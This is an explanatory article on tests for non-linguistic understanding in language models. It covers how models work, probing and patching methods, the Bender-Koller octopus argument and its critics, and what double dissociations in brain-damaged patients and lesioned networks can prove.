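# Tests for non-linguistic understanding in language models

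## What non-linguistic understanding means

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text how to continue a passage. Such a model can accurately describe a carrot as a tapered root vegetable, usually orange, that is sweet and crunchy when raw and has feathery leaves. But a model that learned only from text has never seen orange or bitten into anything, so it is unclear what it grasps about carrots beyond how people use the word "carrot".

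Non-linguistic understanding, if it exists, is a grasp of meaning that goes beyond knowing how words relate to other words. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, illustrate the sceptics' case with the word "tickle". A model can use the word properly, but a person who understands it connects it to a sensation rather than to another word. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) makes the same point about thirst, which a model can learn to talk about from text without ever having felt it.

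Both examples rely on bodily feeling, which is only part of what people know about things. People also know that a carrot fits in a coat pocket, snaps when bent, and grows with its thick end up. A program that feels nothing might still grasp facts like these. Whether it does depends partly on how the program works and partly on what "non-linguistic" means.

### How a language model works

The first step turns text into numbers. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a list called the vocabulary. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), developers derive this list from a body of text before training starts and never change it afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, which starts from single characters and keeps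 merging the most frequent neighbouring pair until the list reaches the planned size. Common words end up whole, while rarer ones are split into pieces, so "highest" might become "high" and "est".

A token's number in the list is only a label, so the model replaces it with an embedding, a long row of numbers that can be pictured as a point in space. Training moves tokens with similar surroundings to similar places. "Coffee" and "tea" end up close together because both appear near "drink", "sip" and "brew". The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them, $\frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This closeness reflects only the words that tokens appear near, so training can place "coffee" beside "tea" without any separate information about drinks.

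One embedding per token is too crude, since "bank" would get the same one in a sentence about money and a sentence about rivers. So the model passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, giving more weight to the relevant ones, and a second step then reworks each token's numbers separately. The layer adds its result to what was already there:

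$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the row of numbers for one token after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations.

After its final layer, the model converts the last token's activations into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again. The model produces an explanation of carrots by repeating these steps. In an example from *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), the model continues the text "process of knowledge" with "acquisition", then a comma, then "justification".

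The probabilities come from training. Developers feed in real text, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, of which GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Formally, training raises the sum

$$\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1})$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $k$ is the number of earlier tokens in view. Suppose the text runs "carrots are usually orange" and the model gives "orange" a probability of 0.2. The penalty is $-\ln 0.2$, about 1.61. If an adjustment lifts the probability to 0.6, the penalty falls to about 0.51. Whatever a model knows about carrots after this stage, it acquired because knowing it made some penalty of this kind smaller.

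A text-only model learns only from text, including computer code. A vision-language model also takes images. In the usual design, an image encoder turns a picture into rows of numbers, a small connecting network maps those rows into the language model's word-embedding space, and the language model processes them together with the text. LLaVA, for example, joins an existing image encoder to an existing language model. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that most frontier models are now vision-language models. A chatbot's ability to recognise a carrot in a photograph is therefore not evidence about what a model can learn from text alone.

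Many models also receive further training on checked answers. The model produces several answers to a mathematics or programming problem, an automatic checker marks each one right or wrong, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the answers marked right more likely. This training rewards correctness rather than likeness to human writing. Both text-only and vision-language models can receive it. It provides feedback that the training documents do not contain, but feedback on mathematics and programs gives a model little information about what objects such as carrots look like.

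### Three senses of "non-linguistic"

Knowledge can be non-linguistic in its format, its content or its use. Writers on language models often switch between these senses, but a model's knowledge could be non-linguistic in any one of them and not in the other two.

A representation is a pattern inside a system that carries information. Its format is non-linguistic if it does not consist of words or sentences of any natural language. Every activation trivially meets this definition because it is a row of numbers. A more interesting criterion also requires that sentences with the same meaning produce nearly the same pattern, such as "the carrot is in the drawer", a paraphrase of it and its French translation.

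Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025), in *What does it mean to understand language?*, use the term "shallow understanding" for a process that ends in an abstract representation, one that holds across paraphrases and languages but rests only on patterns of language use. They think the language areas of the human brain work this way, and write that such a system "only knows how people talk about" things in the world. A model that worked this way would have representations in a non-linguistic format, but they would contain nothing about carrots themselves, and the model could not use them outside language.

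Content is non-linguistic when it concerns things other than words, such as colours, places and forces. Its format can be anything, including plain English. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a language model running as an agent, a program that carries out tasks over many steps, can keep a notes file and consult it. The file might contain the line "the carrots are in the cellar, left of the stairs", where the content is a location and the format is an English sentence. If the model can only repeat or reword that line, the knowledge has no use outside language.

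An encyclopedia is in the same position, and Mitchell and Krakauer report the view that language models are more like libraries and encyclopedias than intelligent agents. A sceptic may reply that the line in the file is about a cellar only for a human reader. That objection is part of the dispute over whether a system can learn meaning from text at all.

Knowledge is non-linguistic in use when it helps with tasks that do not involve language, such as picking the carrots out of a crate, playing chess or continuing a tune. Knowledge could be non-linguistic in this way only. Suppose a model's notes contain a single rule, written in English: when a symbol recurs, write down whatever followed it last time. Someone lays out coloured tiles and codes them as A, B, C, A, B. The rule gives C, which is the right tile. The model has completed a task with no language in it by using an English sentence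 about symbols that contains nothing about colour.

This sense is awkward to apply to text-only models because they receive every task as text. A chess game, for example, is given as a list of moves in notation. A task should count as non-linguistic if a person could do it without language, which is true of both chess and arithmetic.

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between formal competence, knowing the rules and patterns of a language, and functional competence, using language to do things in the world. Functional competence relies on abilities that also work without language, such as reasoning and following a situation. The two distinctions overlap but are not the same, because a task such as asking a neighbour for a lift takes functional competence and still involves language.

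None of this settles which of the three, if any, deserves the name "understanding".

### Terms from linguistics and neurology

Linguistic form is the observable part of language: the words, their order and how often they occur together. In a widely cited 2020 paper, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defined meaning as the relation between linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) sets out this definition, then disputes the conclusion they drew from it.

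Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two senses of the related word "semantics". One is the meaning of words and their combinations, which they count as part of knowing a language. The other is general conceptual knowledge, the kind a person uses to understand a picture with no caption. Knowing that "carrot" can follow "peel the" shows some knowledge of word meanings, while a person who recognizes a muddy carrot in a field is using conceptual knowledge, even if they don't know the English word.

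Grounding is a connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for that does not run only through other symbols. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system without grounding, which defines its symbols only by other symbols, to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads to more entries. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) retells this comparison.

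Neurology is relevant because brain damage can impair some abilities while sparing others. Aphasia is the loss or impairment of language after such damage, typically from a stroke or a degenerative disease. Global aphasia severely impairs both speech and comprehension.

*Agnosia* (Huang, 2025) defines agnosia clinically as the inability to identify an object using one or more of the senses. The textbook chapter *Sensory Agnosias* (2011) narrows this to cases where the sense works and the knowledge survives, but what the person perceives does not lead to recognition. This excludes a blind person who fails to recognise a rose, because the sense itself is gone, and a person with dementia who has lost the knowledge of what a hammer is. In the chapter's example, a patient copied a picture of a carrot, including a stray line drawn through it, without recognising the vegetable.

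### What the tests observe

A behavioural test scores a model's answers to questions without examining how the model produces them. It works on any model, including those whose internals are secret, and allows a direct comparison with people who take the same test. However, a right answer can have several causes. A model that correctly answers "orange" when asked the colour of a carrot may have some grasp of the colour, its training text may have contained that question and answer, or "orange" may simply be the most likely word near "carrot". Rewording the question or changing the details rules out some of these explanations, but the evidence remains indirect.

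An internal test examines a model's activations. The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property out of the activations without changing the model. The researcher might feed in the names of a few hundred vegetables, record the activations for each, train the probe to pick out the orange ones, and then test it on new names. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the model, and that the model may never use the information a probe can read.

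Activation patching deals with the caution about use. The researcher runs the model twice, say on "the colour of a carrot is" and on "the colour of a lime is", and then repeats the lime run with some activations copied in from the carrot run. If the output swings towards "orange", those activations help to produce the answer. The usual score is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{lime}}}{P_{\text{carrot}} - P_{\text{lime}}}$$

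where each $P$ is the probability of "orange" in that run. With made-up values of 0.9 for the carrot run, 0.1 for the lime run and 0.7 after patching, the effect is 0.75, meaning that the copied activations restored three quarters of the difference.

Ablation is a cruder method, in which researchers disable chosen parts of the model, for example by setting their activations to zero, and see which abilities fail. Researchers call this lesioning when they mean to imitate brain damage.

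All these methods need access to the model's parameters, so researchers outside the companies that build the largest models mostly apply them to small models.

The kind of test needed depends on which sense of "non-linguistic" is meant. Behaviour alone cannot settle a claim about format, because two systems that work differently inside can give the same answers. A claim about use concerns what a model can do, so it can be checked by giving the model the task. Claims about content are harder to test, because a model could produce fluent sentences about colour either by understanding colour or by remembering sentences well. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the evidence for a capacity is strongest when the model's answers hold up when the questions are reworded, its activations encode the relevant property, and changing those activations changes the answer.

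## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

Testing whether a text-only model understands carrots makes sense only if such a model could understand them. Some researchers think it could not, because the meaning of a text is not in the text. The best-known argument for this view comes from Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding, 2020). *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) calls their conclusion the most commonly accepted view. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, however, about half of the language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

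### Bender and Koller's argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. The text from which a language model learns contains only form.
3. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning from that text.

Step 1 depends on their definition of meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$ between the expressions $E$ of a language and the communicative intents $I$ that people use them to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it. The intent behind "open the window" concerns a real window, but intents can also concern abstract things, such as a bank account, or made-up situations.

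According to step 2, training text supplies the expressions without the intents. Bender and Koller illustrate the consequence with a model that learns from all the Java code published on GitHub but never sees what any program does when it runs. They admit that asking this model to run a program would be ridiculous. They think this is because the training data leave out what programs do, which is the meaning of the code, and that English text leaves out the world in the same way.

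The argument covers only models that learn from text alone. Bender and Koller allow that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from sentence pairs that people have labelled by whether one follows from the other. By the same reasoning, feedback on whether a model's programs run correctly would probably count as more than form, so the argument applies less clearly to today's chatbots than to the models of 2020.

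Their main illustration is a story in which two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and in time can predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

The octopus handles small talk well, since a chatty reply only has to fit the conversation. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it. The octopus has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said about similarly worded projects. A may well accept this reply, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender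 and Koller think the octopus fails here, because useful advice requires matching words to real things.

They also gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a text-only model from 2019. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. When they had it continue "Three plus five equals", it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once produced a story with no number. They concluded that GPT-2 could not do such sums, and argued that no pure language model could.

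### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

Bender and Koller build on two older arguments. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers written Chinese questions by following rulebooks. To people outside, the answers look like those of someone who understands Chinese, even though nobody in the room does. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

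Searle assumed that a system could handle linguistic forms perfectly without understanding them. His Chinese room passes every behavioural test by stipulation, so no such test could reveal its lack of understanding. Bender and Koller think that a system which learned only from form would eventually make mistakes that a behavioural test could detect.

Harnad's symbol grounding problem, from 1990, is how a machine's symbols could mean something in themselves and not only to the people who read them. He illustrated it with the example of trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that Harnad was asking about the meaning of symbols, which is a separate question from whether the machine understands anything. He raised the problem only for programs built from explicit symbols and rules, and he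 thought it could be solved by linking the symbols to sensory representations. Language models work with vectors (rows of numbers) instead. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the problem still arises, because numbers that summarise how words occur together seem no more connected to the world than dictionary entries are.

### Whether meaning must reach outside language

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the idea that words get their meaning from the things they stand for. "Justice" stands for no object, and people readily understand "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists. Even "postage stamp" does not depend on any particular kind of object, since people would still recognise a stamp if it were made of clear glass, were larger than a house, or existed only online.

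A thing is a stamp, roughly, because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. The meaning of "stamp" therefore depends on its connections with "pay", "letter" and "deliver". Philosophers call the view that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts conceptual role theory. Piantadosi and Hill compare it with the equation $f = m \cdot a$ in physics, which relates force, mass and acceleration without fully defining any of them. Most people cannot say what mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about the equation still have meaning.

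If this is right, a model that has learned how stamps, letters and delivery go together already has part of the meaning of "stamp". The octopus lacks some parts of the meaning of "coconut", such as how one looks, but has others. Piantadosi and Hill compare the octopus to people who used the word "water" before anyone knew its chemical composition. They also conclude that nobody can tell what a model means from its training data or design, only from how its internal states relate to each other.

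Piantadosi and Hill's examples count against the view that the meaning of a word is the object it stands for. Bender and Koller's definition is broader, since a speaker can have intents about justice or imaginary accordions. To refute step 1, Piantadosi and Hill must also claim that an intent is a matter of conceptual role. They make this claim, arguing that a model's sentences express a kind of intent because they come from internal states that play such roles.

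A harder problem is that the same network of relations can fit different worlds. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ instead of H₂O. Before chemistry, people on both planets would draw the same inferences with the word "water", yet they would be talking about different liquids. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent, so something outside the network has to connect it to this world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise holds that even a theory of meaning based on inference needs some contact with the world, such as pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat".

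Piantadosi and Hill can accept that a text-only model lacks reference, the link between a word and what it stands for, because they treat reference as one optional part of meaning. Such a model still has the relations between concepts, so the disagreement is partly about whether those relations alone should be called "meaning".

### Whether text is only form

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, dispute step 2. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student named Luke who texts the same sentence. The tracks mean nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

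Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which was wrong, and his one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. So his beliefs cannot connect his word to Peano. According to causal theories of reference, which Putnam and Saul Kripke developed, the connection is historical: people used the name for Peano, others picked it up from them, and the chain eventually reached Luke. Speakers can also rely on experts, so someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with the word "elm".

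Training text consists of words with histories of this kind. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the text is more than bare form, and that these histories might let a model's words refer to things even if the model has no access to the histories. Whether the words do refer then depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses them or is more like the ants, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open.

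The main reason to doubt that a model's words refer to anything is that reference may require intentions that models may lack. Kripke, in a passage quoted in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), says that people who learn a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they heard it from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts that reference depends on things outside the speaker's head but argues that intentions also play a role. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the required intention can't be very sophisticated, since small children refer to things without thinking about linguistic communities, but they don't claim that models have even a simple intention of this kind.

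They end with Izzy, a person who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen of text. They expect most people to accept that Izzy's word "Peano" refers to Peano. That may be so, but readers will assume Izzy has intentions because he is human, and whether a language model has intentions is the point in dispute.

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen's argument succeeds, it shows only that a model's words stand in the right relation to the world. As they note themselves, Bender and Koller ask a different question, which is whether a model can learn that relation. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. A model's word "carrot" could refer to carrots in the same way, but that would not be evidence that the model knows what a carrot is like.

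### What would give a model's vectors content

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask about the internal states that produce a model's words. They first separate five uses of the term "grounding". Sensorimotor grounding links a word to sensory or motor representations, relational grounding links it to other words, and epistemic grounding links it to a store of facts. Communicative grounding is the work speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing. These four connect representations to one another but don't explain how any of them came to be about the world. Only referential grounding, a link between a representation and the thing itself, answers Harnad's question.

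To explain how such a link arises, they draw on philosophical theories of mental content, which start from information. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but it represents fire only if some system uses it that way. Use is not enough either, because a representation must be able to be wrong, and the theories explain this through history. For example, certain cells in the visual part of the brain respond to edges, and evolution kept them because they did so. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and firing when no edge is there is an error.

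By this standard, a model's internal state would be about carrots if it carried information about carrots, the model used that information, and selection or learning had given the state that function. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models meet these conditions, particularly those trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers. They do not claim that such models understand anything.

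Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that adding senses would not solve the problem by itself. They imagine millions of people wearing an implant, the "sensorigraph", that records everything they see, hear, feel and do. A network could learn to predict the next few seconds of these recordings, just as a language model predicts the next token. It would richly link words to sights and movements, but it would still have learned only from recordings of other people's contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that the recordings would carry far more information about the world than text does. They regard this as a difference of degree, so in their view training a model on images as well as text is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

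### Traces of the world in text

Even if steps 1 and 2 are both true, the conclusion also assumes that a learner cannot infer something hidden from its visible effects, which scientists do all the time. Piantadosi and Hill point out that people can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, because gravity produced that movement. Similarly, human thought about the world produced the text. They also cite a mathematical result that in some cases the shape of a system with many dimensions can be reconstructed from a single quantity recorded over time. This result shows that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner could recover, though it does not prove that text is rich enough to learn meaning from.

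*To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, develops the point with colours. Suppose the octopus has worked out from messages where every colour word lies on scales from light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out, without knowing what the scales look like. It then comes ashore, and A shows it one example of each extreme. It can now identify lavender, although nobody has shown it anything lavender. It seems to have learned the word partly from the messages and partly from the examples on land. Bender accepted in an online discussion of the paper that a small "toe hold" in the world, combined with the structure of language, could in principle let a learner work out a great deal.

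Text may already contain some of that grounding. Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, short lines that state what a piece of code should return, such as "assertEquals(f(x)," followed by the correct result. Bender and Koller reply that a learner can benefit from such lines only if its developers have equipped it to recognise and interpret them. The essay answers, and this seems right, that no special equipment is necessary, because a model has to work out what $f$ does to $x$ to predict what comes after the comma, so predicting the text includes running the code.

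English text contains measurements, recipes, directions and reports of what happened next, though none of these is an exact equivalent of a unit test. Most models are too small to store more than a fraction of their training text, so they cannot memorise them all. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that a model must therefore find another way to guess missing words, and that this requires semantics. The internal maps that models form of situations described to them provide some evidence for this.

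The traces that the world leaves in text can also mislead. People write about black sheep more readily than white ones, because ordinary things are not worth mentioning, so frequencies in text do not match those in the world. *To Dissect an Octopus* adds that a passive reader, who cannot test guesses by acting on them, may pick up correlations without the causes behind them and go wrong when circumstances change.

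### Chalmers on thinking without senses

Many sceptics argue more simply that language models do not think because genuine thought requires senses and the models have none. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) denies that thought requires senses. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, a floating man who comes into existence suspended in air, with his sight blocked and his limbs not touching, and is aware that he exists.

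Chalmers's example is an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic. Such a system seems conceivable, and he holds that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He considers several possible reasons. One is that every concept is partly sensory, which is plausible for "red" but not for "two". Another is that every thought depends on contact with the environment, which is plausible for thoughts about water but not for the thought that two plus two is four. The sceptic needs a claim that holds for all thoughts, but these are plausible only for some.

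A pure thinker could also have thoughts about itself, about logic and about causes. It could even form hypotheses about the outside world if they were abstract enough, such as the hypothesis that certain quantities exist and obey certain laws.

Chalmers concedes that a pure thinker would have substantial limits. It could not fully grasp redness, pain or loudness. It would lack full concepts of bodily actions such as walking and dancing, and would not know how to ride a bicycle. It would probably have only a mathematical conception of space. It could not think "that one" about an object in front of it, and could hardly think about Barack Obama or water, since it would have no connection to either.

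Language would remove some of these limits. Chalmers uses the term "pure thinker/talker" for a being that can understand and produce text but has no other senses. It could pick up the name "Obama" from others and so think about Obama, much as Luke does with Peano, but its grasp of "red" would remain partial. He compares it to Mary, a character in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. In real life, people born blind learn colour words without seeing colours.

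Chalmers says that his arguments are quick and far from conclusive, and that they do not show that any language model thinks. They also leave Bender and Koller's main question open. Chalmers stipulates that a pure thinker has concepts and that a pure thinker/talker understands language, whereas the octopus would have to learn to understand messages from the patterns in them. He makes a good case that a lack of senses does not rule out thought, but he does not explain how thought could come from text.

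OpenAI tested GPT-4 on standardised exams with and without image input, and the scores were typically equal or very close. Chalmers expects two powerful models of similar size and design to do about equally well on text tasks if both receive the same information, one as images and the other as text. In slides for a 2023 debate, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, he answered that models need sensory grounding for some sorts of understanding but not for good performance on cognitive tasks.

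### Which positions a test could refute

Søgaard sorts the debate into five positions. He distinguishes inferential meaning, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from referential meaning, which concerns relations between text and the world. The table shows what each position implies for a text-only model.

| Position | What the model has | Consequence for tests |
|---|---|---|
| Form only | No meaning of either kind | Failure on some test (Bender and Koller), or none (Searle) |
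| Inferential meaning only | Relations among concepts | Success where text carries the relations, gaps where it does not |
| Reference through matching structure | Relations arranged like the things they describe | Its vectors can be lined up with those of, say, an image model |
| Reference through the community | Words that refer because of their history | None |
| Reference for chatbots only | Inferential meaning, with reference added by human feedback | None that depends on behaviour |

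Searle holds the form-only position, on which language models process the form of language without understanding its meaning, and Søgaard reads Bender and Koller the same way. Piantadosi and Hill credit models with inferential meaning, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models' words can refer to things through the linguistic community. Søgaard groups Coelho Mollo and Millière with those who think that, among language models, only chatbots can refer, because the two emphasize human feedback.

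He finds this last position absurd. Suppose a model already answers so well that feedback training leaves its parameters unchanged. The files before and after training would be identical, yet only the later one would refer to anything. But anyone who accepts the example of the ants and Luke already agrees that identical marks can differ in whether they refer. Any theory that bases reference on history has this odd consequence, and under such a theory nobody could tell which file refers by examining the two files.

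The view that a model's words refer through the linguistic community is just as hard to test. Søgaard objects that, on this view, a model would count as understanding even if it had learned only that full stops often precede capital letters. Mandelkern and Linzen, however, claim only that a model's words may refer, and they acknowledge that the model might be incompetent about the facts, so good and bad answers are equally compatible with their view.

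Matching structure is much easier to test. If the vectors for English and French words form similar enough patterns, an algorithm can line them up and extract a dictionary without being given any translations. This has worked, and Søgaard takes it as evidence that models learn more than inferential meaning. A dictionary only connects one language to another, though, so the similar results with image models are better evidence. They support what Søgaard calls "weak" reference, because the word vectors match another representation of the world and not the world itself. His own view combines matching structure, which suits colours, with community history, which suits names.

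Bender and Koller's position is hard to refute with a test. They predict that a system trained only on form will fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", which means only that such a test exists. If a model passes one test, a defender can always say that the test was not sensitive enough. They come close to making this defense themselves when they discuss translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages. They write that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on translated examples, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but then suggest that it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding.

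Their specific predictions were easier to check, and have held up badly. *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of their prompts on GPT-3, a larger text-only model released in 2020. GPT-3 got the arithmetic right, so the claim that no pure language model could do simple sums was false. After some careful prompting, it also produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière remarked that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the coconut catapult. Bender replied to such results that the story is meant to show what is missing from the octopus's input, and was never really about which conversations it could get through. That reply protects the argument but gives up the prediction.

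A text-only model will fail to pick a coconut out of a pile of fruit, but only because it has no visual input. A more informative experiment gives the model a few links between words and the world and measures how far it can extend them. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe one by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 the numerical screen codes for some colour names and asked for the codes of others. It did well on colours whose codes it had not been given, as the octopus did with lavender.

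## What a dissociation can prove

Researchers can also study whether understanding can exist apart from language by testing people with brain damage. When a patient loses one ability and keeps another, neuropsychologists call the pattern a dissociation. How strongly a dissociation supports the claim that the two abilities are separate depends on the exact pattern and on what "separate" means.

### From association to double dissociation

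The weakest pattern is an association, in which two abilities fail together. This suggests that both depend on the same part of the mind, but they may depend on separate parts that lie next to each other in the brain, so that one stroke destroys both. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) gives this as the standard reason for distrusting associations. If a patient loses both speech and the ability to solve puzzles, it doesn't follow that solving puzzles requires speech.

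In a single dissociation, one ability fails and the other survives. This may happen only because one task is harder. Suppose tasks A and B draw on one shared resource, of which a healthy person has 100 units. Task A needs 50 units and task B needs 80. If an injury leaves a patient with 60 units, the patient passes A and fails B, even though there is only one system. Davies quotes a realistic example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, in which a patient can read common words but not rare ones, and nobody would conclude from this that the brain has a separate system for reading rare words.

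A double dissociation adds a second patient with the reverse pattern, who fails A and passes B. No amount of the shared resource can produce this reverse pattern. A patient with fewer than 50 units fails both tasks, one with 50 to 79 fails only B, and one with 80 or more passes both.

In practice nobody knows how much each task needs, which is why it takes two patients. Let $a$ and $b$ be the unknown amounts that the tasks need, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ the amounts that the two patients have left. The first patient passes A and fails B, and the second does the opposite:

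$$a \le r_1 < b \qquad \text{and} \qquad b \le r_2 < a$$

So $a$ would have to be both smaller and larger than $b$, which is impossible.

Two patients show how such evidence can overturn a theory. After brain surgery, HM could repeat six digits but could not form lasting memories of new events. KF, who had a head injury, could repeat only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. The dominant theory in the 1960s was that everything passes through short-term memory on its way to long-term memory. HM fits this theory, because an injury could spare the first stage and damage the second. KF does not, and when Shallice heard about the case, he at first thought it was theoretically impossible.

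### When scores only seem to cross

Real patients get scores rather than passes and fails, and this lets the problem of difficulty back in. Imagine a single resource again. Performance on task A holds up well until the damage is severe and then collapses, while performance on task B declines steadily. Two patients might then score as follows (the numbers are made up):

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
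| Mild damage, 70 units left | 95 | 70 |
| Severe damage, 30 units left | 10 | 30 |

The first patient is better at A than at B, and the reverse is true of the second. But the second patient is worse than the first at both tasks and has simply lost more of the same resource, so the pattern only resembles a double dissociation.

Davies explains that Shallice's remedy is to compare the patients with each other on each task. The first patient must do significantly better than the second on task A, and the second significantly better than the first on task B. Differences in the amount of a single resource cannot produce this pattern, as long as having more of the resource never makes anyone worse at a task.

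### Double dissociations that mislead

Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, thought the pattern could conclusively prove that two functions depend on different areas of the brain. Davies argues that it never proves this. It rules out one rival explanation, and researchers must then choose the best of those that remain.

Two tasks can show a perfect double dissociation even though both use the same two resources and neither has a system of its own. Suppose task A needs 80 units of resource M and 50 of resource N, while task B needs 50 of M and 80 of N. An injury that lowers M to 60 makes a patient fail A and pass B. An injury that lowers N to 60 makes a patient pass A and fail B.

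In *Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) found something similar in an artificial neural network. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, may read "river" as "ocean", and they usually read concrete words better than abstract ones. One patient, CAV, did the opposite, reading 55% of abstract words correctly but only 36% of concrete ones. The obvious explanation is that the brain stores the meanings of concrete and abstract words in different places.

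The network learned to go from the spelling of 40 words to their meanings and then to their sounds. Half the words were concrete, such as "tart", and half were abstract, such as "tact". A direct pathway led from letters to meaning, and a second, "clean-up" pathway corrected a rough meaning towards that of a word the network had learned. Both pathways handled every word. The only built-in difference was that concrete words had more features of meaning. Plaut and Shallice then removed connections at random, repeating each kind of damage 50 times:

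| Damage | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of connections at the start of the direct pathway | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 70% of connections into the clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

These averages cross in the strict way that Shallice's remedy requires. This happens because concrete words have more features for the clean-up pathway to use, so they survive damage to the direct pathway better. Severe damage to the clean-up pathway removes this advantage, while the direct pathway can still handle many abstract words.

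*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026), a study of similar damage to modern language models, describes this result as crossed deficits "without separate modules". That is right if "modules" means modules for concrete and abstract words. But the two pathways were separate, and the result depended on damaging one or the other.

Chance can also produce a double dissociation. In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), Plaut looked at individual cases of damage to this network instead of averages, and found that random damage to the same pathway could produce either deficit. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), Juola and Plunkett got apparent double dissociations from a network with a single mechanism, and attributed them to the two ends of an ordinary bell curve. This is a worry for a field that relies on single patients,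 since the most striking cases are probably the most likely to be written up.

In a second well-known dissociation, some patients lose their knowledge of living things but keep most of their knowledge of objects, and others show the reverse. Hillis and Caramazza (1991), in *Category-Specific Naming and Comprehension Impairment*, described two patients, one with unusually good and one with unusually poor knowledge of animal words, and concluded that the brain organises word meanings by category.

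In *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, Farah and McClelland (1991) tested a different explanation, that people know living things mainly by how they look and objects more by what they are for. They had students underline descriptions of appearance or of function in dictionary definitions. Visual descriptions outnumbered functional ones by 7.7 to 1 for living things but only 1.4 to 1 for objects. They then built a network with 60 visual and 20 functional units for meaning, and no division between living and non-living things.

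Destroying 80% of the visual units cut the network's accuracy at matching names and pictures to 22% for living things and 80% for objects. Destroying 99% of the functional units left accuracy at 100% for living things but cut it to 73% for objects. So damage to one kind of information looked like the loss of one category.

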